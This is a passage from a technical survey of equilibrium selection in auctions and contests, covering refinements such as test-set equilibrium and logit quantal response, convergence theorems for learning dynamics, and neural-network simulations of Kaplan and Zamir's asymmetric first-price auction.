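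The equilibrium in the first row is proper but not locally envy-free. It results if Carl's mistakes are much more likely than Bob's, and Bob's much more likely than Ann's. Bob then ignores the chance that Ann will bid too low and worries only that Carl might bid too high. He is willing to pay up to 1 per click for the second slot, because at that price he earns 2(2 − 1) = 2, the same as he would earn from the last slot for free.

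Test-set equilibrium treats the two risks as comparable, and in this example no bid by Bob passes. Suppose Carl bids 0.5. Any bid above Bob's is a best response for Ann, because her own bid doesn't affect her price, so she might bid only just above him. Bob could then win the top slot with a slightly higher bid, at a price of about his current bid b. He would earn 4(2 − b) instead of 3, which is an improvement if b is below 1.25. Any bid below Bob's is a best response for Carl, who might bid only just below him. Bob would then pay almost b for each of his two clicks and earn about 2(2 − b). A slightly lower bid would give him the last slot for free and earn him 2, which is better if b is above 1. To pass, Bob's bid would therefore have to be both at least 1.25 and at most 1. A higher bid by Carl only raises the lower limit, and he can't bid less than 0.5 without envying Bob.

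So this auction has no test-set equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Milgrom and Mollner prove that every pure test-set equilibrium is locally envy-free, and that with three bidders and three slots one exists if and only if

v₃/v₂ ≤ (κ₂² − κ₁κ₃)/(κ₂² − κ₂κ₃),

where vᵢ is the i-th highest value and κᵢ the number of clicks in slot i. Here the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0. If the middle slot received three clicks instead of two, the right side would be 5/6, and the bids 1.25, 1 and 0.67 would form a test-set equilibrium. Milgrom and Mollner suggest that where none exists, it is less clear that bidding would converge at all. That is a conjecture about behaviour, and the non-existence result alone doesn't establish it.

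Locally envy-free equilibrium can also be too lenient. With a single slot, it requires only that the loser would not want to win at the current price. In the 10-and-6 auction this rules out (0, 12), but it allows the weak bidder to make any bid from 6 to 10, including dominated ones. Norman (2019), in *Evolutionary stability in the generalized second-price auction*, argues for testing instead whether a population that plays the equilibrium could resist a few players who bid differently. If the whole population bids in every auction and the permitted bids are close enough together, every equilibrium that passes this test is locally envy-free. The converse is false, because in Norman's counterexample the equilibrium with the same outcome as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is locally envy-free but does not pass.

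### When the test set removes nothing, or everything

Milgrom and Mollner's supplement gives an auction in which test-set equilibrium fails to rule out an inefficient outcome because it considers only one deviation at a time. Six bidders value winning at 29, 19, 9, 8, 7 and 6, and winners pay their bids. The first bidder can win alone, the second can win with one of the last four, or the last four can win together. The last four value winning at 30 in total, more than any other possible set of winners, so it is efficient for them to win. But in one test-set equilibrium the six bid 28, 19, 9, 0, 0 and 0, and the first bidder wins.

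None of the three bidders bidding zero can change this by bidding up to their own value, even if one rival also switches to another best response. To change it, the last four would have to raise their bids together. Test-set equilibrium does guarantee an efficient outcome in the related menu auction, where everyone can bid on every decision the auctioneer might take.

Some finite games have no test-set equilibrium, even with randomisation. Milgrom and Mollner construct a three-player game whose only Nash equilibrium fails the third condition. One player's choice in that equilibrium is justified only if she believes that her two rivals are at least as likely to slip together as one of them is to make a particular harmless slip alone. A test-set equilibrium does exist in every finite game that has two players or is a potential game, meaning that all the players' incentives follow a single common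 function.

In almost all finite games, however, every Nash equilibrium is a test-set equilibrium. The exceptions require coincidences in the payoffs, such as exact ties between an equilibrium action and an unused one. Auctions have many such ties, which is why the refinement can rule out some of their equilibria.

### When the perturbation decides

The test set leaves two bids for the uninformed bidder, 0 and 1, which give the seller revenues of 0 and 0.5. Abraham and colleagues choose between them by adding a third bidder who appears with small probability ε and bids at random. They call an equilibrium tremble robust if it is the limit, as ε goes to zero, of undominated equilibria of the auctions with this extra bidder.

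Suppose the third bidder's random bid is uniform between 0 and 1. When the item is worth 1, the informed bidder still outbids the uninformed bidder, so the third bidder doesn't affect the uninformed bidder's payoff. When the item is worthless, the uninformed bidder may win it and have to pay the random bid. If he bids b, his expected loss is εb²/4, so his best bid is 0. For b = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is only about 0.0006, but his bid doesn't affect his payoff in any other way.

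A second perturbation has no third bidder. Instead, there is a tiny probability δ that the informed bidder is short of money, in which case her budget is uniform between 0 and 1 and she can't bid more than that. This doesn't matter when the item is worthless, since she bids 0 anyway. When it is worth 1, the uninformed bidder may win it for less than 1. His expected gain from bidding b is (δ/2)(b − b²/2), which is largest at b = 1. Milgrom and Mollner point out that this perturbation, as plausible as the first, selects the opposite equilibrium.

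If both perturbations are possible, and one ignores the even smaller chance that they occur together, the uninformed bidder's best bid is

b = δ/(δ + ε).

Any bid between 0 and 1 is then optimal for some ratio of the two probabilities, however small both of them are:

| Small perturbation | Uninformed bidder's bid | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A random third bidder | 0 | 0 |
| A random third bidder, three times as likely as a budget limit | 0.25 | 0.125 |
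| A random third bidder and a budget limit, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A budget limit on the informed bidder | 1 | 0.5 |

Abraham and colleagues also mention a case in which the informed bidder's mistakes don't depend on what she knows, and the uninformed bidder then bids the item's average value, here 0.5. They prefer the random third bidder because a bid above 0 relies on the informed bidder to set a fair price every time, and they doubt that anyone would take that risk in a real advertising market. This is a good reason if stray bids are in fact common in that market and tight budgets are rare. A programmer who makes learning algorithms occasionally bid at random also chooses a perturbation.

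The same problem arises in the war of attrition, where the ratio of two tiny probabilities can select any member of a family of equilibria, and in auctions like the wallet game. Abraham and colleagues describe a 2009 paper by Nathan Larson in which each bidder also has a small private value for the item, and the equilibrium that survives depends on whose private value varies more. They also cite Liu's 2014 proof that a suitable choice of these private values can select any of the equilibria Milgrom found in 1981. They report Hashimoto's 2013 result that adding a random bidder to the generalised second-price auction eliminates the efficient envy-free equilibrium that had made the auction look attractive.

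One response is to require robustness against every small perturbation, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed in 1986 as strategic stability. In some games no single equilibrium is this robust, so the solution is a set of equilibria such that every slightly perturbed game has an equilibrium near some member of the set. In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, Govindan and Wilson (2025) justify this idea without starting from perturbations. They require a solution to contain an equilibrium that is rational at every stage of the game, and not to change when one adds irrelevant strategies or players. For games without coincidences in the payoffs, they prove that these requirements lead to the outcomes of stable sets, under Mertens's later definition of stability.

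Stability does not select among the uninformed bidder's bids from 0 to 1. Each is his only best bid under some perturbation, so the stable set must include them all. This result does not depend on an arbitrary choice, but it allows revenue to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Another approach compares the equilibria by their payoffs. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player at least as much and some player more. In Kaplan and Zamir's auction, Equilibrium 1 payoff-dominates the other two because higher losing bids hurt both bidders. With one informed bidder, the uninformed bidder always earns zero and the informed bidder earns (1 − b)/2, so the equilibrium with b = 0 payoff-dominates the others. Abraham and colleagues note that an earlier refinement by Einy and others, which combines repeated elimination of dominated strategies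 with payoff dominance, selects the same equilibrium as adding a random third bidder.

Payoff dominance assumes that bidders can coordinate on an equilibrium that suits them all, and it can conflict with weak dominance. In the second-price auction with values 10 and 6, the equilibrium bids (10, 0) give the bidders payoffs of 10 and 0, while (10, 6) gives them 4 and 0. Payoff dominance therefore rules out (10, 6), the only equilibrium in which neither bid is weakly dominated. It also doesn't rank (10, 0) against (0, 12), because each bidder prefers the equilibrium in which they win. Most of the interesting cases of multiple equilibria in contests involve the same conflict.

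Risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Selten developed in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, can select an equilibrium in such cases. When two players have two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by departing from it alone.

In the earlier entry game, a lone entrant gains 0.5 before costs, and each bidder gains 1/6 if both enter. Suppose entry costs 0.2 for bidder 1 and 0.3 for bidder 2. In one equilibrium, only bidder 1 enters. Bidder 1 would lose 0.3 by staying out and bidder 2 would lose 0.133 by entering, so the product of these losses is 0.04. In the other, only bidder 2 enters. Bidder 2 would lose 0.2 by staying out and bidder 1 would lose 0.033 by entering, so the product is about 0.007. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium with the larger product, in which only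 the lower-cost bidder enters.

This is because entering is less risky for bidder 1 than for bidder 2. Bidder 1 should enter unless she thinks the probability that bidder 2 will enter is above 0.9. The corresponding limit for bidder 2 is 0.6. If both are very unsure what the other will do, bidder 1 is more likely to enter.

The method is harder to apply to auctions with many bids and a continuum of equilibria. It compares equilibria in pairs, and the losses it multiplies are often zero, since a bidder can frequently change a losing bid without affecting her payoff.

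### Logit quantal response

The tremble-based refinements treat mistakes as vanishingly rare. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, allows them to be common but makes costly ones less likely. In the logit version, a player who expects to earn u(b) from a bid b chooses it with a probability proportional to

exp(λ·u(b)).

If λ is 0, all bids are equally likely. As λ grows, the player puts more probability on the best bids. In equilibrium, every player responds this way to the others' actual bid probabilities, including their mistakes. As λ grows without limit, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria, so the method is a refinement as well as a model of behaviour.

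Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) applied logit equilibrium to all-pay auctions in *Rent Seeking with Bounded Rationality*. They proved that if all bidders value the prize equally, there is only one logit equilibrium for each λ, and it is symmetric. With three bidders who value the prize at 1, the Nash equilibria form a continuum. As λ grows, the logit equilibria approach the symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder bids at most x with probability √x. The Nash equilibria in which one bidder often stays out while the other two compete are not limits of logit equilibria.

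The model also explains why people in laboratory all-pay auctions often spend more in total than the prize is worth, which Nash equilibrium cannot do. In every Nash equilibrium of this example, expected total spending is 1. With bids capped at 1, solving the logit equation gives expected total spending of about 1.39 when λ is 5 and 1.19 when λ is 20. Bidders lose money on average because they sometimes bid too much, and competition prevents their rivals from recovering the difference.

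Logit choice is less helpful where many bids are equally good, because it then makes them equally likely. Suppose bids in the 10-and-6 second-price auction are whole numbers from 0 to 12 and the strong bidder wins ties. In one limit of the logit equilibria, she bids each number from 7 to 12 with equal probability, and the weak bidder does the same from 0 to 7. She always wins, and the average price is 3.5, compared with 6 if both bid their values. In two other limits, her lowest bid is 8 or 9, and the average price is 4 or 4.5 respectively. The price also depends on which bids the rules permit. If they allowed bids in cents, but only between 0 and 1, the weak bidder would make more very low bids and the average price would fall.

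*Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions* (2019) uses a weaker condition that doesn't fix a formula for the probability of each bid. It considers equilibria that are limits of behaviour in which every action has positive probability and a better action is never less likely than a worse one. This excludes (0, 12) from the 10-and-6 auction. When the weak bidder makes every bid with positive probability, the strong bidder earns more by bidding 10 than by bidding 0, so she cannot bid 0 more often than 10. The condition allows (10, 6), because bidding one's value is then strictly best for both bidders and they can do so almost always.

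## What does theory guarantee about where learners end up?

A refinement is a criterion for selecting an equilibrium, whereas a convergence theorem would show that bidders who follow a particular learning rule must reach it, wherever they start. Theorists have proved several such theorems for auctions and contests, but almost all concern games with only one equilibrium outcome.

### Three kinds of learning

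Suppose the same bidders meet round after round and choose from a finite list of bids. Write bᵢᵗ for bidder i's bid in round t and b₋ᵢᵗ for her rivals' bids. Under fictitious play, she picks the bid that would have earned the most against their past bids:

bᵢᵗ⁺¹ maximises uᵢ(b, b₋ᵢ¹) + … + uᵢ(b, b₋ᵢᵗ) over all bids b.

Her regret after T rounds is the extra amount she could have earned by making the best single bid in every round:

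Rᵢ(T) = max over b of Σₜ uᵢ(b, b₋ᵢᵗ) − Σₜ uᵢ(bᵢᵗ, b₋ᵢᵗ).

A learning rule is no-regret if a bidder who uses it has regret per round, Rᵢ(T)/T, that shrinks to zero or less whatever her rivals do. Hedge, one of many such rules, gives each bid b a probability proportional to exp(η·Uᵢ(b)), where Uᵢ(b) is the total that b would have earned so far and η sets how strongly she responds to it. This is the logit formula applied to past payoffs. Fictitious play is not a no-regret rule, because a rival who can predict her next bid can exploit it every time.

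Under projected gradient ascent, the bidder keeps a list xᵢᵗ of the probabilities with which she makes each bid and updates it by

xᵢᵗ⁺¹ = Π[xᵢᵗ + ηₜgᵢᵗ].

The gradient gᵢᵗ lists what each bid would earn on average against the rivals' current strategies, ηₜ is the step size, and Π replaces the result with the nearest valid list of probabilities. Suppose a bidder chooses among three bids with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the bids would earn 1, 2 and 0. With a step size of 0.1, the sum in brackets is (0.6, 0.5, 0.2), which adds up to 1.3. Π then subtracts 0.1 from each entry, which gives the new probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The rule is no-regret if the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√t.

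### The latest bids and the average

Learners may converge in their latest strategies, or only in the average of their play over all rounds so far. In an all-pay auction with known values, the latest strategies can cycle. Suppose two bidders with values 10 and 6 start at zero, bid in whole numbers and take turns choosing best responses, and the strong bidder wins ties. The weak bidder raises his bid to 1, the strong bidder matches it, and they continue this way until she bids 5. He can then no longer win at a profit, so he drops to zero. She drops to zero too, and the cycle starts again.

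Best responses can never settle in this auction, because it has no equilibrium without randomisation. More gradual learning rules often fail to settle too. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues cite proofs that learning dynamics do not converge in games with mixed equilibria, and can cycle or become chaotic even in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

Average play can converge to equilibrium even if the bids never settle, because this auction is equivalent to a zero-sum game. If we divide each bidder's payoff by her own value and then add her rival's bid divided by the rival's value, the two altered payoffs always add up to 1. Neither change affects which bid is best for her, since she doesn't control her rival's bid. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that average play under fictitious play converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games, and the same is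 true if both players use no-regret rules. With a fine grid of bids, the seller would therefore earn about 4.8 per round in the long run. But this auction has only one equilibrium, and the argument doesn't extend to three bidders with values 10, 6 and 6, who have a continuum of equilibria.

An average can also hide which equilibrium the bidders are playing. If they play (10, 6) in half the rounds of the second-price auction and (0, 12) in the other half, the average price is 3, but the price in each round is either 6 or 0.

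### Monotonicity and the Minty condition

Most general convergence theorems assume that the game is monotone. Let g(β) be the gradient at the strategies β, which points in the direction that raises each player's own payoff fastest. The game is monotone if, for any two sets of strategies β and β′,

⟨g(β′) − g(β), β′ − β⟩ ≤ 0,

where the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add up the results. For a single player, this means that the payoff function is concave, so its slope falls as one moves to the right. The game is strictly monotone if the inequality is strict whenever β and β′ differ.

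A strictly monotone game has at most one equilibrium. If β and β′ were two different equilibria, no player could gain by moving from either towards the other, so ⟨g(β), β′ − β⟩ and ⟨g(β′), β − β′⟩ would both be at most zero. Adding them shows that ⟨g(β′) − g(β), β′ − β⟩ is at least zero, which contradicts strict monotonicity. A theorem that assumes strict monotonicity therefore can't explain how learners choose among several equilibria. Bichler and colleagues use the same reasoning to conclude that second-price auctions are not strictly monotone once bidders may use different strategies.

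The Minty condition is less demanding. It requires a set of strategies β* such that, for every β,

⟨g(β), β − β*⟩ ≤ 0.

This means the gradient never points away from β*, so a very small step along it doesn't take the players further from β*. Bichler and colleagues show that the symmetric second-price auction meets the Minty condition but is not monotone, while the symmetric first-price auction fails both conditions. They consider only bid functions that rise everywhere and assume that a bidder's rivals all use the same bid function. These restrictions exclude the threshold equilibria of the second-price auction.

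The failure is easy to see in the first-price auction with two bidders and values uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose both bidders use the same bid function, made of two straight pieces that meet at value ½, with slopes s₁ and s₂. In equilibrium both slopes are ½. A longer paper by the same group, Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, in *The Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, gives the gradient for the two slopes:

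(3 − 2s₁)/(16s₂) + 1/(24s₁) − 1/3 and (5 − 3s₁ − 7s₂)/(48s₂).

At slopes of 0.8 and 0.2, these are 0.156 and 0.125, so gradient ascent raises both slopes. The first slope moves away from ½ faster than the second moves towards it, so overall the bidders move away from the equilibrium, which violates the Minty condition. It also violates monotonicity, because the gradient at the equilibrium is zero. This happens because high types' bids lie close together when the second piece is so flat. A bidder with a high value can then overtake many rivals by bidding slightly more, and a steeper first piece raises all her high bids.

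This detour is temporary. The paper proves that gradient ascent always reduces a weighted distance from the equilibrium, 10(s₁ − ½)² + 26(s₂ − ½)², so the bidders reach the equilibrium from any starting slopes. The proof covers two bidders who share one bid function with two pieces, but simulations with up to sixteen pieces also converged. This explains why learning works in a simple auction where the standard theorems don't apply, but that auction has only one equilibrium.

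### Why no regret is not enough

No-regret rules give a weak guarantee in every finite game. If every player uses one, average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are joint distributions of bids from which no bidder would gain by committing in advance to one fixed bid.

Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction both value the item at 1. In Nash equilibrium they both bid 1 and earn nothing. Now suppose they bid the same amount as each other in every round, but the amount varies between rounds. It is zero in 37% of rounds, and it is at most b with probability 1/(e(1 − b)) for any b up to 0.63, where e is about 2.718. Each bidder wins half the ties and earns 0.37 per round on average. If one of them switched to a fixed bid b in this range, she would win whenever the other bid less, and would earn an average of (1 − b) × 1/(e(1 − b)) = 1/e, which is the same 0.37.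 Neither has any regret, but the seller receives only 0.26 on average instead of 1.

These bidders could do better by bidding slightly more than usual in every round, because they would then always win. Regret doesn't measure this gain, because it compares their bids only with a single fixed bid. In a correlated equilibrium, no bidder can gain by replacing a particular bid with another whenever she would have made it, which rules out such adjustments too. In first-price auctions with known values, every correlated equilibrium has essentially the same outcome as truthful bidding in a second-price auction. Hedge and gradient ascent don't guarantee correlated equilibrium, though some much more complicated learning rules do.

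### First-price auctions with known values

Gradient ascent guarantees more than the absence of regret. Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, show that its average play approaches a smaller set, which they call semicoarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, a bidder cannot gain from either of two kinds of change:

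1. She picks some of her bids and, whenever she would make one of them, bids at random among all her other bids instead, with equal probabilities.
2. She arranges some of her bids in a circle and, whenever she would make one of them, tosses a coin to choose one of its two neighbours.

Three bidders who value the item at 1 and always bid the same amount as each other fail the first test. Let ℓ be the lowest amount they ever bid. When they all bid ℓ, each wins a third of the time and earns (1 − ℓ)/3 on average. If one of them instead bid a random amount between ℓ and 1, she would always win and earn (1 − ℓ)/2 on average. With only two bidders, each earns (1 − ℓ)/2 from the tie, so the test can't rule out their low bids.

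The theorem shows that if at least three bidders share the highest value, every outcome that can occur in a semicoarse equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. If only two do, the result depends on which bids the rules allow. Adding low bids to the grid is enough to restore convergence, because a random higher bid then tends to be cheaper. Ahunbay and Bichler prove most of this for price competition between firms, which includes the first-price auction as a special case.

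*Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) drops the requirement that three bidders share the highest value. In its model, values are whole numbers v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ …, and each bidder chooses a whole-number bid from zero to one less than her value. The two bidders with the highest values use gradient ascent with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and the others may bid in any way the rules allow. Over time, average revenue is at least v₂ − 2 and the winner's average value is at least v₁ − 2. If v₁ exceeds v₂ by 2 or more, the bidder with the highest value bids exactly v₂ in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

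In the 10-and-6 auction, the strong bidder therefore ends up bidding 6 almost all the time, and the weak bidder, who can bid at most 5, almost never wins. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction gives the same outcome, but under these rules it is also the only equilibrium outcome. If the weak bidder could bid above his value, 7, 8 and 9 would be equilibrium prices too. The theorem doesn't cover that case.

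The proof removes the top bidder's low bids one at a time. For each bid, Ahunbay and colleagues construct a function of the two learners' strategies that gradient ascent tends to increase whenever the top bidder gives that bid positive probability. Because the function has an upper limit, the bid must become rare, and the proof then moves on to the next. The resulting bound is exponential in v₂, so the theorem allows extremely slow convergence. It also concerns average play, and doesn't guarantee that the latest strategies settle.

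If the two highest values are equal or differ by 1, the auction can have equilibria with different prices. When both are 10 and no other bidder values the item at more than 7, both top bidders bidding 8 is an equilibrium, and so is both bidding 9. When two bidders have values of 7 and 6, both bidding 5 is an equilibrium, and so is the first bidding 6 and the second 5. In both examples, the theorem allows either equilibrium, or switching between them, so it doesn't determine which of the two prices results, though they differ by only one step.

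Earlier work on other learning rules is partial. Ahunbay and colleagues describe a 2022 paper by Xiaotie Deng and others on mean-based rules, under which bidders rarely choose a bid whose average past payoff is clearly lower than another's. These bidders' latest bids converge to equilibrium if at least three of them share the highest value. If only two do, convergence is certain only on average over time.

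### First-price and all-pay auctions with private values

When values are private, a strategy assigns a bid to every value, and coarse correlated equilibrium requires that no bidder, whatever their value, would gain by switching to a fixed bid. In *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, Ahunbay and Bichler (2024) study when only the usual equilibrium meets this requirement. They assume that all values are drawn independently from one distribution F and that all bidders use the same bid function at any given moment. In the all-pay auction, the usual equilibrium is then the only coarse correlated equilibrium for almost any distribution. In the first-price auction, this holds if F is strictly concave, which means that low values are more likely than high ones.

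A comparison with two bidders shows why the shape of F matters. Suppose both bid zero whatever their values, so a bidder with value v wins half the time and earns v/2. If she switched to her usual equilibrium bid, she would win every time:

| F(v) | Equilibrium bid | Payoff from winning every time at that bid | Payoff from sharing at a price of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| √v (concave) | v/3 | 2v/3 | v/2 |
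| v (uniform) | v/2 | v/2 | v/2 |
| v² (convex) | 2v/3 | v/3 | v/2 |

She gains by returning to the equilibrium bid if the distribution is concave, but prefers to share if it is convex. She would do even better by bidding one cent, so bidding zero in every round is not a coarse correlated equilibrium. But the bidders can make such a deviation unprofitable by varying their common bid, as in the example where both values were 1. Ahunbay and Bichler construct coarse correlated equilibria for non-concave distributions in which bidders with high values make the same low bids. They conclude that the absence of regret alone can't rule out collusion between bidding algorithms, though this doesn't show that any particular algorithm would collude.

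The theorem also holds for other distributions if every learner's bids always rise strictly with value, but Ahunbay and Bichler know of no algorithm that imposes this. For the all-pay auction, they prove that a learner using Hedge gets close to equilibrium on a fine grid if it trains by self-play, in which it assumes that its rivals always use its own current strategy. Such self-play can't reach an asymmetric equilibrium, even if the auction has one.

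Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, extend semicoarse equilibrium to private values. They prove that the average play of gradient learners approaches the set of semicoarse equilibria in any finite game with private information, if the learners know their exact expected payoffs. They then calculate how far these equilibria can be from the usual equilibrium in two-bidder first-price auctions where values and bids lie on a grid of ξ equal steps between 0 and 1. When values have the distribution F(v) = v², the largest average squared distance from the usual equilibrium bids is roughly 1/(10ξ). With 20 steps, bids in even the worst semicoarse equilibrium are therefore typically within about 0.07 of the usual equilibrium bid of 2v/3.

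So gradient learners seem to avoid the low-price collusion that the no-regret condition allows. Beyond the concave case, however, no proof exists that the set shrinks towards the equilibrium. The evidence is numerical, and the calculations become too large on very fine grids. The set also shrinks slowly when F is very convex or when the bidders' values are nearly certain. Bürgermeister and colleagues study only symmetric distributions. They leave asymmetric ones open because the equilibrium rarely has a simple formula with which to compare the results.

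Even a complete theory along these lines couldn't settle which equilibrium learners reach in Kaplan and Zamir's auction. The solution concepts are nested:

Nash ⊆ correlated ⊆ semicoarse ⊆ coarse correlated.

The semicoarse set therefore contains all Nash equilibria and all mixtures of them. If bidders may bid above their values, it includes outcomes close to Equilibrium 1, where the seller earns 3.99, and to Equilibrium 3, where she earns 5. A proof that learners approach this set would not rule out either outcome. To establish selection, a theorem would have to show that learners reach one equilibrium rather than the others, and from which starting points.

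### Tullock contests and proportional allocation

The standard theory works much better in contests where spending a little more always buys a little more of the prize. Under proportional allocation, or the Kelly mechanism, each player pays her bid and receives a share of a divisible resource equal to her share of the total bids. If her payoff rises in proportion to her share, this is the Tullock lottery with r = 1, except that she receives a share of the prize instead of a chance of winning it.

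In *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026) study players who value a share x at a·ln x, where a may differ between players. They prove that this game satisfies a weighted version of strict monotonicity, so it has a unique equilibrium. If every player uses gradient ascent with suitable step sizes, their latest bids converge to this equilibrium.

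Best responses converge as well, even if all the players change their bids at the same time, as long as the rules set a high enough minimum bid. If the other players bid s in total, a player's best response is

(√(s² + 4as) − s)/2.

With two players and a = 10, both bid 5 in equilibrium. The theorem requires a minimum bid above about 1.2. If both start at 2 and play best responses, their next bids are 3.58, 4.46, 4.81 and 4.94, and the distance from equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. In simulations with 2 to 20 players, best responses came extremely close to equilibrium within 15 rounds, while gradient ascent with a fixed step size took between 117 and 252 rounds.

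Convergence depends on the players using the same kind of learning rule. When Ben Mazziane and colleagues mixed two rules in one population, the bids sometimes failed to reach the equilibrium, although average payoffs stayed close to their equilibrium levels. So a unique equilibrium doesn't guarantee that every combination of learning rules will reach it.

The Tullock lottery also has only one equilibrium. Ben Mazziane and colleagues cite proofs that fictitious play converges to it, and that players who all use no-regret rules earn their equilibrium payoffs on average.

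None of these theorems covers the contest between three identical players with r = 1.4, which has four equilibria without randomisation. Best-response dynamics that start at any of the four stay there, so where the players end up depends on where they start.

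## What happened when learners faced auctions with several equilibria?

No theorem shows where learners end up in Kaplan and Zamir's auction, so the evidence comes from simulations. The main ones are in *Learning Equilibria in Asymmetric Auction Games* (Bichler, Kohring and Heidekrüger, 2023), which applies neural pseudogradient ascent (NPGA) to that auction, to a procurement auction with a continuum of equilibria, and to several larger auctions. In each of the first two auctions, all the runs ended with much the same strategies. The bidders' losses at those strategies were mostly small, but in the procurement auction their profits were higher than in any known equilibrium.

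### How NPGA works

Each bidder has a small neural network that takes her value and returns a bid. In the single-item auctions, the network's 141 adjustable parameters determine her whole bid function. The bids can't be negative, but they can exceed her value.

The obvious way to train such a network would be to work out, auction by auction, how a slightly higher bid would have changed the payoff. This fails in a first-price auction. A slightly higher bid makes no difference to a loser and only costs a winner money, so every auction gives a reason to bid less or no reason to change, and all bids fall to zero. The benefit of a higher bid appears only in the average over many auctions, because it turns a few losses into wins. NPGA therefore works with average payoffs:

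1. Draw a large batch of values, 262,144 for each bidder in the single-item auctions.
2. Take one bidder's network and add small random numbers to all its parameters. Replay the batch with this altered network against the rivals' current bids, and record the average payoff. Do this 64 times with different random numbers.
3. Estimate the direction in which the average payoff rises fastest by adding up the alterations, each weighted by the payoff it earned.
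4. Move the bidder's parameters a small step in that direction.
5. Do the same for the other bidders, then start again with a new batch.

If εₚ is the p-th alteration, φₚ the payoff it earned, P the number of alterations and σ their standard deviation, the estimate in the third step is

(1/(σ²P)) · Σₚ φₚεₚ.

In a first-price auction with two bidders and values uniform between 0 and 1, suppose a bidder with value v bids sv and learns by adjusting s, while her rival bids half his value. At s = 0.4, she earns 0.16 on average. Raising s by 0.05 would increase this to 0.165, and lowering it by 0.05 would reduce it to 0.152. From these two changes, she estimates that her average earnings rise at a rate of 0.133 per unit of s, so she raises s towards its equilibrium value of 0.5.

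A bid that never wins doesn't affect the average payoff, so there is no direct information for NPGA to use in changing it. The bid can still change, because it depends on the same parameters as winning bids.

Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained one network for all bidders, which can only lead to a symmetric equilibrium. *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) gives a sufficient condition for NPGA to converge. Asymmetric bidders need separate networks that learn against each other, and no convergence guarantee covers the asymmetric auctions in the 2023 experiments.

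### Ten runs of Kaplan and Zamir's auction

Bichler, Kohring and Heidekrüger divided all the amounts in Kaplan and Zamir's auction by ten, so the weak bidder's value lies between 0 and 0.5 and the strong bidder's between 0.6 and 0.7. Each bidder's network started by bidding that bidder's value. Each of the ten runs simulated 68 billion auctions over 2,000 rounds of updates and took just under ten minutes on one graphics card. The bidding converged to an equilibrium that they call BNE 2.

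They measure closeness in three ways. The first is the share of her equilibrium payoff that a bidder would lose by using her learned bids against a rival who follows the equilibrium. The second is the usual utility loss in relative form, which is the share of her best possible payoff against the rival's learned bids that she loses by using her own learned bids. The third is the root-mean-square distance between her learned bids and her equilibrium bids. The table gives averages over ten runs and also includes the auction with values up to ½ and 1, which has only one equilibrium.

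| Auction | Bidder | Loss against equilibrium rival | Loss against learned rival | Distance from equilibrium bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values up to ½ and 1 | strong | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.010 |
| Values up to ½ and 1 | weak | 0.7% | 5.2% | 0.013 |
| Kaplan and Zamir's | strong | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.011 |
| Kaplan and Zamir's | weak | 16.9% | 2.3% | 0.054 |

BNE 2 must be Kaplan and Zamir's Equilibrium 2, whose lowest winning bid is 0.4 on this scale. The label is ambiguous because Bichler, Kohring and Heidekrüger write that the weak bidder overbids in BNE 1 and 2, while in Kaplan and Zamir's numbering he overbids in Equilibria 2 and 3. BNE 2 could therefore be either of those. But the research group's public software, bnelearn, numbers the three equilibria in the same order as Kaplan and Zamir. BNE 2 also can't be Equilibrium 3 because the weak bidder's loss is reported as a share of his equilibrium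 payoff, which is zero in Equilibrium 3, so the loss would be undefined.

Whether a distance of 0.011 or 0.054 is small depends on how far apart the equilibria are. In Equilibrium 2 the strong bidder bids v/2 + 0.1, and in Equilibrium 3 she always bids 0.5. The difference falls from 0.1 at her lowest value to 0.05 at her highest, which gives a distance of 0.076. The other gaps follow in the same way from the bid functions:

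| Bidder | Runs to Equilibrium 2 (average) | Equilibrium 2 to Equilibrium 1 | Equilibrium 2 to Equilibrium 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.076 |
| Weak | 0.054 | 0.155 | 0.086 |

The strong bidder's bids are clearly closest to Equilibrium 2. The weak bidder's average distance from that equilibrium is almost two-thirds of the gap between Equilibria 2 and 3, so his bids alone would be much weaker evidence for it.

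The standard deviations limit how far any single run can have ended from Equilibrium 2, which the averages alone do not. Among ten numbers, none can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. The strong bidder's distance from Equilibrium 2 has a standard deviation of 0.0085, so it was at most 0.037 in every run, and no run can have reached Equilibrium 3. The weak bidder's distance has a standard deviation of 0.016, so it was at most 0.103 in every run, and no run can have reached Equilibrium 1 as Kaplan and Zamir write it.

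However, the three equilibria belong to a continuum, and each equilibrium in it has a different lowest winning bid. If the strong bidder exactly followed the equilibrium whose lowest winning bid is 0.38, or the one where it is about 0.42, her distance from Equilibrium 2 would also be about 0.011. A typical run therefore falls somewhere in that range, but the results do not show that learning picks out 0.4, which stands out only because Kaplan and Zamir used it in their example.

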